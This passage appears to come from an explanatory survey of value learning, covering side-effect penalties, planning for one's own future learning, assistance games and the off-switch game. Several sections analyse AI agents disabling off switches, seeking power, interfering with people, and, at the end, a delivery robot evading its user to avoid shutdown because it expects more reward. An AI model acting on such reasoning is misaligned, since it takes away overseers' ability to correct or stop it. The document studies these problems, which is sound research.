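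If the answer takes ten steps on average, V̄ gets a weight of only 0.1, but it covers the whole future. At the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues use in their experiments, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 250, so the assistant should give up a good deal of immediate reward to avoid permanent damage.

### A crate and a passer-by

Turner and colleagues tested this standard on attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method Turner had proposed with others in 2020. AUP subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward. To calculate the penalty, the agent estimates how much an action would change its ability to achieve each of a set of randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing. It then averages the sizes of those changes, so gains in ability count against an action as much as losses do.

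The experiments used two small gridworlds with a reward for standing on a goal square. In Options, the quickest route pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays. In Damage, the quickest route bumps into a pacing human. The researchers ran an AUP agent and an ordinary agent for ten steps, then calculated how well each could do from the position it had reached if it learned the true objective. Neither agent had seen the true objectives in advance. The table shows the AUP agent's lead.

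| True objective | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions: share on which AUP led | 78% | 49% |
| Same functions: average lead | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Same functions: median lead | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal, with a penalty of 2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact reverse of that objective | −2 | −20 |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the large leads are unsurprising, because AUP's designers built it to pass these tests. The last row is more informative. Even when the human turned out to want the crate in the corner, the careful agent had lost very little, because it could still push the crate there. If the human had wanted the crate elsewhere, an agent that had already pushed it into the corner couldn't have got it out again.

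The random objectives give weaker support. AUP helped with most of them in Options but made almost no difference for the typical objective in Damage, and Turner and colleagues don't know why. They showed that their game has solutions similar in form to AUP, but didn't prove that AUP itself solves it.

### Taking the sushi

Rewarding an agent for leaving future tasks possible can also encourage this kind of care. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagine that after its current task, an agent will get a second, unknown one in the same surroundings. Each possible second task is to reach a particular state, and the agent treats all states as equally likely targets. A task adds γᴺ to the extra reward if its target is N steps away, and nothing if the agent can no longer reach it. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every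 future task that needs the vase.

A simpler method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. That works until the task itself requires an irreversible step. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after the first egg, this reward no longer discourages further irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen. The future-task reward still discourages this, because a burnt kitchen rules out many more tasks than a broken egg.

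However, the future-task reward also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. If a person is about to eat some sushi, no later task can involve that sushi, so the agent gains by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. Their remedy is a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, which represents what would have happened by default. The agent imagines a second agent that has followed the baseline since the start, and gets credit for a future task only when both have reached the target. If they need N and N′ steps, the task contributes

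γ^max(N, N′).

The imaginary agent can't reach the sushi after the person has eaten it, so the real agent gains nothing by stopping the person from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline.

They tested the idea on a sushi conveyor belt, a vase on the shortest path, a box the agent could push into a corner, and a puzzle in which it had to collect two coins without trapping boxes. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per run.

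| Extra reward | Takes sushi | Breaks vase | Traps box | Side effects in coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated the reward exactly, except that they sampled ten future tasks. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. With it, the baseline reduced interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 acts per run, but the agent still caused 0.53 side effects in the two-coin puzzle and 1.04 in a three-coin version that was too large for the exact method.

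The designer has to choose when the baseline starts. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the baseline restarts at every step, then once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, and the agent has no reason to close the door. Starting the baseline at the beginning, when the door was shut, gives the agent a reason to close it, but can also encourage an agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt might put the vase back afterwards and let it smash, as would have happened by default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing this by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact.

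Chance events are harder to handle. If a visitor knocks over the vase on 10% of days, the agent should let that happen on those days and avoid breaking the vase on the others. To do this, it would need to know what would have happened on that particular day, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to give it that information outside a simulation.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says that such methods apply only to fairly simple settings like gridworlds, partly because the agent must observe the full state. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that researchers have mostly studied side effects during evaluation, for example by replacing real tools with simulated ones to expose risky actions.

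### Which goals might turn out to be right?

An agent's caution depends on its prior, the probabilities it gives the candidate goals before the answer comes. Suppose the robot starts out 95% confident in home, when the right figure is 60%. If the message is one step away, the robot compares an expected reward of 0.95 for delivering now with 0.9 for waiting, and delivers immediately. Its true expected reward is then 0.6, when waiting would have given it 0.9. The robot plans correctly for its own learning, but its overconfident prior makes it undervalue the message.

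Turner and colleagues accept that the prior is hard to specify, and see existing methods as ways to behave reasonably without getting it exactly right. A uniform prior over states can work for vases, even without using the fact that people like them, because an agent with an intact vase can still reach states in which it is broken, but an agent with a broken vase can't reach states in which it is intact. Such a prior helps less when preserving one option destroys another, since the agent then has to know which matters more. For example, a robot that can carry either medicine or flowers before the shops close can't choose between them by counting reachable states.

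### Whose options stay open?

An agent can also prepare for many possible goals by acquiring money, equipment or access. While waiting for the address, the robot might reserve the only parking space at each building, leaving other drivers with nowhere to stop. In the game with a late answer, this tendency is strongest when the agent doesn't discount the future or when every state has the same average reward. In either case, the best policy before the revelation is to maximise POWER.

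Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing the world with people might stop them from correcting it, or might travel out of their reach. Neither problem can arise in their game, because the agent always receives the answer on schedule. Outside the game, as *The Veto Variable* argues, shutdown leaves fewer goals attainable, so an agent that values its options has a reason to avoid being shut down.

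One response is to penalise gains in ability, as AUP does. Turner and colleagues also tried a version without the absolute values in AUP's penalty, which discouraged gains in ability and rewarded losses. This version behaved exactly like AUP in both gridworlds, so those experiments can't show whether an agent is better off protecting its abilities or limiting them.

Krakovna's baseline helps in a different way, because the agent gets no credit for being better placed than if it had done nothing. If people were going to switch it off anyway, it gains no extra reward by resisting. But if they want to switch it off because of something it has just done, it would still be running in the baseline, so it has a reason to stay on.

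Both AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose protecting people's options instead. For each goal a person might have, their robot estimates the discounted probability, C, that the person would achieve it if they tried. It measures the person's power as

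log₂ Σ C²,

with the sum running over the possible goals. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of four goals has a power of 2 bits. The robot doesn't try to find out which goal the person actually has.

This gives the robot a reason to check before it does something irreversible. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives each goal a C of 0.891 if the robot obeys the first order immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys.

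The same objective gives the robot a reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham find that it would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also gain more power than it gives people, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

It matters a great deal whose options an agent protects and how it measures them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in gridworlds to increase one user's influence over future states. Depending on the conditions, this reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, compared with a reference assistant. Even a single user can lose out when an assistant maximises their influence. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment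 and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that such an assistant may prefer an interface that controls things irrelevant to all of the user's possible goals to one that would let the user achieve every goal.

Heitzig and Potham suggest combining their approach with an assistance game. The robot would start by protecting a wide range of human goals, then give more weight to the more likely ones as it learned. The designer could adjust how quickly the robot learned and forgot, and so control how soon it stopped protecting goals it had come to think unlikely.

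## How can an agent compute its own future learning?

So far, the delivery robot could predict its own learning with a line or two of arithmetic, because there are only two possible delivery addresses and it usually hears from its user only once. An agent with a realistic task might get hundreds of hints about its goal, and what it learns from one will affect which others are worth seeking.

An exact calculation treats the agent's belief state as its position and works out where each action might take it. Let b be the agent's present belief, a an action and o something it might then observe. Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief, b′, which depends on a and o. The most reward the agent can expect from b onwards is

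V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ],

where R(b, a) is the immediate reward, averaged over the candidate goals, and the sum covers the possible observations. P(o | b, a) is the agent's forecast of what it will hear, and b′ is what it would then believe. V(b′) contains another "max", which stands for what the agent would do with that belief. A problem of this form is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. For a value learner, the part it can't observe is the goal.

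Suppose the user is in the park again, but the gate is now locked, so the robot has to fetch a pass before it can go in and ask. Fetching the pass has a penalty of 0.02, and going in to ask has a penalty of 0.03. The robot can also wait where it is, at a penalty of 0.01 per step, but it learns nothing by waiting. As before, it assigns a 60% probability to home being the right address, a correct delivery is worth 1, and the user always answers truthfully. The robot's best plan is to fetch the pass, ask, and deliver to whichever address the user names, which is worth 0.95 after the two penalties.

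The robot can find this plan by drawing a tree of everything it might do and hear. But it has five actions, and if each could lead to any of three observations, a tree ten steps deep would have 15¹⁰ branches, or about 577 billion. Beliefs also become harder to store as the number of candidate goals grows, since a belief about two addresses takes one number and a belief about a thousand goals takes 999.

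The computation gets harder if the agent also has to track what the user believes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that reminds a forgetful person of things they have seen. The assistant needs a belief about what is in the person's memory, which can grow at every step, and standard POMDP methods often struggle with belief spaces that large.

### Too little foresight

Practical planners therefore simplify their forecast of what they will learn. The crudest simplification is to plan as if the current estimate were true, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. The robot assumes that the item belongs at home, goes straight there expecting a reward of 1, and gets 0.6 on average. A TI-ignoring agent that adopts its single best guess plans this way. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls such controllers' learning purely passive,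 because they learn from whatever happens to them but never explore.

The alternative is much older than value learning. In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" for controllers whose actions steer a system and reveal how it works. Unlike ordinary adaptive control, which uses only past observations, dual control also accounts for future ones. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step as the formula above does, solves the problem in principle. The calculation is usually impractical, so engineers have been devising approximations ever since.

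They also asked when a controller could safely skip the calculation. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts the main answer, from Bar-Shalom and Tse. For systems with linear dynamics and a penalty that grows with the square of the error, they argued that certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the controller's actions don't affect how uncertain its later estimates will be. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the "only if" half and gave an example in which the actions do affect that uncertainty but certainty equivalence is still optimal.

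Suppose a robot sets the heating for someone whose preferred temperature it doesn't know. If the person's comments are equally informative at any temperature, the robot can aim for its average estimate each day. But if the person comments only when uncomfortable, the robot's choice of temperature affects what it learns, and it might do better to try a slightly colder room.

The result doesn't hold for every agent that has no influence over its evidence. The robot whose user was on a plane couldn't affect the message, but certainty equivalence would have made it deliver immediately, which was worth 0.6, when waiting one step for the message was worth 0.9. The robot's penalty wasn't quadratic, since a delivery to the wrong address was worth nothing.

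A planner with one-step lookahead considers a single action and what it might observe as a result, and assumes that it must then act on what it knows. At the locked park, the robot learns nothing about the address by fetching the pass, so fetching it and then delivering to home scores 0.58. Delivering straight to home scores 0.6, so the robot does that. If it looked one more action ahead, it would find the plan worth 0.95. Any fixed limit on lookahead can cause this failure when the agent has to prepare before it can learn.

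Tree search can look further ahead by exploring only part of the tree. It simulates many futures, averages the score of each action, and more often tries the actions that have scored well so far. Given unlimited time, it finds the right plan. But *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that with limited time, the search often neglects actions that gather information, because they delay the reward. The planner discovers what an answer is worth only if it happens to simulate the right response to it. Suppose the robot's early simulations pick an address at random after hearing from the user. Asking then appears to be worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, which is less than going straight home, and the search may stop exploring it too early.

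### Too much foresight

An agent can also expect to learn more than it will. In 1995, Littman and colleagues introduced a shortcut called QMDP. The planner works out how much each action would be worth under each candidate goal if it knew that goal from then on, and averages the results using its present beliefs:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) × Q(θ, a).

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that the planner in effect assumes all its uncertainty will disappear after one step. This is quick to compute because the planner only has to solve one ordinary problem per goal, without tracking how its belief changes through the tree.

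The robot at the locked park scores a home delivery at 0.6. It scores fetching the pass at 0.98, because it expects to know the address by the time it has the pass. It scores waiting at 0.99 for the same reason, so it waits. One step later it knows no more than before, so it computes the same scores and waits again, and it never delivers anything. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that, in general, a planner of this type has no incentive to gain information when it expects the uncertainty to vanish anyway.

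| Method | What the robot does | Reward it expects | Reward it gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | Goes straight home | 1 | 0.60 |
| One-step lookahead | Goes straight home | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Full belief-state planning | Fetches the pass, asks, then delivers | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| QMDP | Waits forever | 0.99 | Loses 0.01 per step |

Neither the certainty-equivalent robot nor the QMDP robot ever asks the user, because the first plans as if there were nothing to learn and the second plans as if it were about to learn everything without asking.

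QMDP's value for a belief is never lower than the true value, so a designer can use it as an upper limit on what better planning could achieve. It is exact in one special case, the assistance game with a late answer that Turner and colleagues studied, provided the human is certain to reveal the objective at the next step. QMDP can also work well in other cases where information arrives soon without any effort from the robot. However, a QMDP robot puts off an irreversible action whenever waiting one more step loses little value, and it can wait too long as a result, even though the delay may look like caution. If the user's flight lasted 20 steps and the item lost a tenth of its value at each step, the robot would value waiting at 0.9 every time and deliver at the end of the flight, when the item was worth only 0.12.

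A planner that tracks its beliefs through the whole tree can still overestimate how much it will learn if its model of the user is wrong. Suppose the robot thinks the user is infallible, but the user is right only 55% of the time. The robot expects 0.95 from asking but gets 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 on average, so it would have done better to go straight home.

### Making the crust before asking about the filling

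*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah, Freire and colleagues, is the standard statement of what this kind of planning can do for a value learner. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah explained that a helpful system can have two modules, one that works out what people want and another that carries it out, or a single module that does both, as in a direct learning agent. He said the idea wasn't new, and that the paper aimed to explain why he was so keen on it. Combining the two functions helps, he said, because the agent's plans can then depend on what it expects to learn later.

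In the paper's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is still at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks which filling she wants, and finishes the pie.

Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another hour, and Alice will be home in an hour. A robot that settles on a goal before acting can guess now and have a pie ready in two hours, with a one-in-three chance of the right filling. Or it can wait to ask her and have the right pie ready in three hours. The assistive robot makes the crust before she gets home, then asks her, and has the right pie ready in two hours. Its plan treats asking Alice as an action like any other, which a system with separate modules for learning the goal and acting on it can't do. If all questions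 have to come before all other actions, assistance becomes equivalent to reward learning.

Shah and colleagues also connected assistance games to belief-state planning. They showed that if the human's way of behaving is fixed, finding the best assistant is the same as solving a POMDP, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recount in *AssistanceZero*. Value learners can therefore use decades of planning methods, though these methods are difficult to apply.

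### Giving advice to people with unknown biases

De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, applied tree search to an assistant that doesn't know a person's goals or biases. The assistant suggests an action and the person decides whether to take it. The person might reject a suggestion because it doesn't suit them or because of a bias, so the assistant needs a joint belief about goals and biases. It also has to consider how informative its advice will be, because it learns nothing about the person from a suggestion that everyone would accept.

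Before each simulated future, their planner draws one possible person, with a particular goal and bias, from its current belief. It then simulates that person's responses all the way down the tree, so it doesn't have to compute its future beliefs explicitly. The delivery robot could do the same at the park. In a thousand simulations, the item would belong at home in about 600 and at the office in about 400. Only those 400 would reach the branch where the user says "office". Sorting the simulations by the user's answer therefore has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule, and the average score on that branch would show that delivering to the office is right.

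De Peuter and Kaski tested the assistant on simulated people. In one task, a person chose from 100 tourist attractions to plan a day out. The assistant didn't know which of 20 topics the person liked or how much they minded paying for admission. About half of the people had an anchoring bias and refused to add anything more than 500 metres from their existing route. Over 75 runs, once people had taken at least 18 actions, those with the assistant had significantly better plans than those with any of the automated alternatives. When the assistant could also change the plan itself, eight actions were enough.

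In the other task, a person managed stocks of three products for 50 steps while over- or underestimating demand. People who received advice earned 185.5 on average, compared with 123.7 for those without it. An automated system that first watched the person and then took over earned 165.6 at best, and one that knew the true reward function from the start earned 187.6. But when a person could take only a few actions, automating everything from the beginning without consulting them worked better.

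These results are clearer evidence for giving advice than for planning ahead. De Peuter and Kaski found that in the day-trip task, their assistant's estimates of people's goals were only slightly better than those of the alternatives. They attribute more of its success to people ignoring bad advice, whereas a bad automated change goes straight into the plan. One alternative also updated its beliefs as it went and could hand back control when unsure, but it still did worse. The better evidence for modelling what the assistant doesn't know is that, in both tasks, the full assistant beat versions that assumed everyone had a certain bias or that nobody did. However, the simulated people all followed the decision model that the assistant used to interpret them, which real people wouldn't do.

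### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues report that, until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Their own game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

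No computer could list a belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. *AssistanceZero* instead trains a neural network to look at everything that has happened so far and predict which type of block belongs in each position. The network keeps a running memory and has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a prediction of the goal;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

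The assistant uses these outputs in a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. In those games, a program knows the rules and can tell who has won. Here, the assistant doesn't know the goal or what the human will do, so the search has to predict both. It tries an action, draws a likely human response from the network, and adds both to the simulated history h to make a longer history, h′. It then runs the network again on h′ and scores the step as

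Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × p(θ | h′).

This formula uses the goal prediction the assistant would have after seeing the human's response. That prediction plays the same role as P(U | h) in Dewey's formula. When a simulated human breaks a block, the goal prediction changes for the rest of that simulation.

For blocks the assistant places or breaks itself, the search can use the prediction from just before the human's response. This reduces random variation without changing the expected reward, because a Bayesian belief doesn't change on average.

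Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network towards actions that have earned reward. Early in training, it mostly learned that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so it ended up doing almost nothing. The table compares assistants playing alongside a simulated human, who imitates real players, on 1,000 games with houses the assistants had not seen in training.

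| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The best version of PPO received reward only for its own actions, plus a bonus for placing the right blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might get more reward by stopping the human from acting and doing the work itself.

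The last row shows that switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned what it needed from the search and could respond without it. An agent may therefore behave as if it foresees its own learning without calculating that learning when it acts. Memory was essential, though, since a version without it contributed nothing to the house in a smaller test.

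We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from foreseeing updates. Unlike PPO, AssistanceZero has a separate goal predictor and a search, and it might have done much better than PPO even if it had planned with its current prediction held fixed. The two reported ablations (tests with a component removed) dropped the memory and a term that stops the goal predictor from fitting recent houses too closely. Neither froze the goal prediction during the search. The game also gives the assistant little reason to plan for learning, since it can't ask questions and can at most place a block and see whether the human removes it.

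For the final comparisons, Laidlaw and colleagues used a more realistic simulated human that combined imitation with planning. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced this simulated human's work by about 65 blocks, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3%.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several of AssistanceZero's most helpful actions followed a correction. For example, when it had made a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

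### Predicting a self that is still changing

The formula for V(b) assumes that the agent will later update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. A system that is still learning may do neither, like the robot that obeys every answer, however unreliable its user. To foresee what it would lose by asking, that robot needs to predict what it will actually do with the answer.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) develops a theory of agents that make such predictions. These agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the environment and the agent together, including how the agent learns. They predict their own actions the way they predict everything else, by updating on their observations, including those of their own past actions. A standard reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, treats its policy as separate from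 the world.

The agent's predictions converge on the truth if its prior gives some probability to the universe it is actually in, a condition called a "grain of truth". This holds even if the agent and its surroundings keep changing. But the condition is hard to meet, because the true universe contains the agent, which is itself predicting that universe. Other agents in it may be predicting the first agent's predictions. Meulemans and colleagues show that an idealised agent can meet the condition while considering every computable universe. They do this with a mathematical construction called a reflective oracle, so the result is a standard for real agents rather than a program to run.

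Meulemans and colleagues mainly study how agents cooperate, but their theory also suits a value learner whose user is learning what to expect from it. As a side effect, an agent that is uncertain about itself can treat its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues welcome this, because it allows two copies of the same agent to cooperate when each sees that the other will probably choose as it does. But Skyrms identified this kind of reasoning as an exception to Good's theorem, so such an agent might refuse to ask its user a question even if asking took no time or effort.

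### How fast can a human and an assistant learn to work together?

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies how well a human and an assistant can do over many rounds if they start without a common language. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

The number of joint policies is enormous. With N possible preferences, Mᴴ human actions and Mᴬ assistant actions, there are

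(Mᴴ to the power N) × (Mᴬ to the power Mᴴ)

of them, which is 10²⁰ if all three numbers are ten. The paper makes this manageable by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each human action is an item that comes with a particular response, and the human picks whichever item suits her preference best. Adding an item helps less when the menu is already good, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with this property.

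They guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round, but they don't find the best menu. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same. This limit applies to the worst case, and many real games may be easier.

The total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), and the pair needs 16 times as many rounds to halve that average. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the human specify a new policy through her actions, the total grows only as the square root of T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on that rate. Whether a pair can match it without a code is an open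 question.

The assistant in this scheme adjusts to the rewards it receives without predicting its own learning. It runs a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each human action. The human's algorithm does the planning and changes policy rarely enough for the assistant to adapt. So over many rounds, an assistant can do well without foresight if it sees the reward each time and its partner rarely changes policy. The delivery robot can't rely on this approach because it delivers only one item, can't take it back, and never observes the true reward.

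### What the usual training of language models leaves out

Developers usually train language-model assistants in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. The reward model and the assistant are Shah's two modules, one that learns the reward and one that acts.

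The comparisons typically cover a single step. Laidlaw and colleagues describe people judging conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. Suppose the delivery robot is a chatbot choosing between "I'll take it to your home" and "Home or office?" The question is useful because the robot can act on the answer, but the scored conversation ends before the answer arrives. Asking gets a high score only if the rater thinks ahead for the robot. The overseer in MONA supplies foresight in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that single-turn training therefore discourages clarifying questions, and that it doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what its user wants.

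This describes the training objective, but the trained model may behave differently. Shah distinguishes how people train a system from how it behaves, and says that training on human feedback can produce a system that acts like an assistant in his sense. If raters reward well-chosen questions, a model can learn to ask them. AssistanceZero's network, after all, kept its skill without the search.

Language models already have some of the parts a planner would need. A model trained on conversations can predict the user's next message as well as its own. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers typically use this predictive model only as a starting point for the policy. The reinforcement learning that follows improves the policy on past data and doesn't use the model to predict how things will change.

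Laidlaw and colleagues propose turning the whole conversation into an assistance game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For a programming assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests the simulated user can't fully see, so the assistant would benefit from finding bugs the user had missed. If a question in the second turn helped complete the task, the assistant would be rewarded for it at the end. But the assistant would learn to predict a simulated user's replies, which may differ from a real person's. In Minecraft, the assistants trained with unrealistically rational partners performed worst.

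## Does foreseeing its own learning keep an agent open to correction?

A direct learning agent listens to its user because it expects to do better afterwards. If the user's attempt to switch it off also gives it information, the same reasoning should lead the agent not to disable the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of this idea, and much of the later argument about value learning and shutdown starts from it.

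The robot moves first and is considering one action. It can take the action immediately, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, and the robot being off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to get the best result for the human.

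Suppose the delivery robot is about to leave the item on the user's doorstep. There is a 60% chance that the user wants it there, which is worth +1. Otherwise someone will steal it, which is worth −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits, the user will let it go ahead if they want the item there and switch it off if they don't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

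Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks U might be positive and might be negative. What it gains over its next best option is the smaller of

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0],

which here means the smaller of 0.6 and 0.4. They compare this to the theorem on the value of free information.

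The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.99. If stopping work to check carries a penalty of 0.02 for the user, waiting is worth only 0.97, so the robot acts without asking. The original game leaves out such penalties. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original game's main results depend on this omission.

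An overconfident robot is hard to correct, so a designer might try to keep the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between.

### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not the delivery is a good idea. If the robot's probability that it is a good idea is p, waiting is worth

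p × (1 − e) − (1 − p) × e = p − e,

while acting is worth 2p − 1. When p is above one half, the robot therefore waits only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the user is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. At 60% confidence it will put up with a user who is wrong almost 40% of the time. At 99%, it will put up with an error rate of just under 1%.

Another of the 2016 results is that a robot certain of U will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake. Sometimes we don't want a robot to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

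Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how small a chance of error can make an agent better off not asking. An assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she wants the booking, and it is then worth 45 on average. But Rob might mishear Alice's answer, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better on average by booking without asking.

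Neth points out that Rob still values information here. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, he would be willing to hear what Alice says, but would book the hotel even if she said no. Deferring means giving up the option to overrule her, so a robot can value learning and still refuse to defer.

Designers liked the off-switch game because they don't know how to write down the right reward function, and a robot that always deferred wouldn't need it. But if humans can be wrong, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and Neth thinks the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. He also doubts that a real agent could be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, since exact updating is computationally intractable. An agent that gives any probability to updating badly will sometimes have reason to refuse free information.

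### Who knows what

The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
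|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the best the human can do is allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. Even though the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, the pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

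Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if the assistant knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

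For a value learner, "everything the human knows" includes what the human wants. At first the robot knows much less about this than the human does, but it is learning, and it can foresee that it will eventually know as much.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn from that source, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference depends on what sources of information the robot has, as well as on how accurate its confidence is.

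Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has developed this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the delivery robot assigns a 60% probability to home and 40% to the office when the user comes to switch it off. After switching it off, the user will carry the item to the right address on foot, but the late delivery will be worth only 0.8. The robot could instead evade the user and find the address in the user's calendar, at a penalty of 0.05.

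| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Goes to the likelier address | 0.60 |
| Lets the user switch it off | 0.80 |
| Slips away, learns the address, then delivers | 0.95 |

If the robot had only the first two options, its uncertainty would make it accept the switch. It prefers the third option because it foresees what it will learn.

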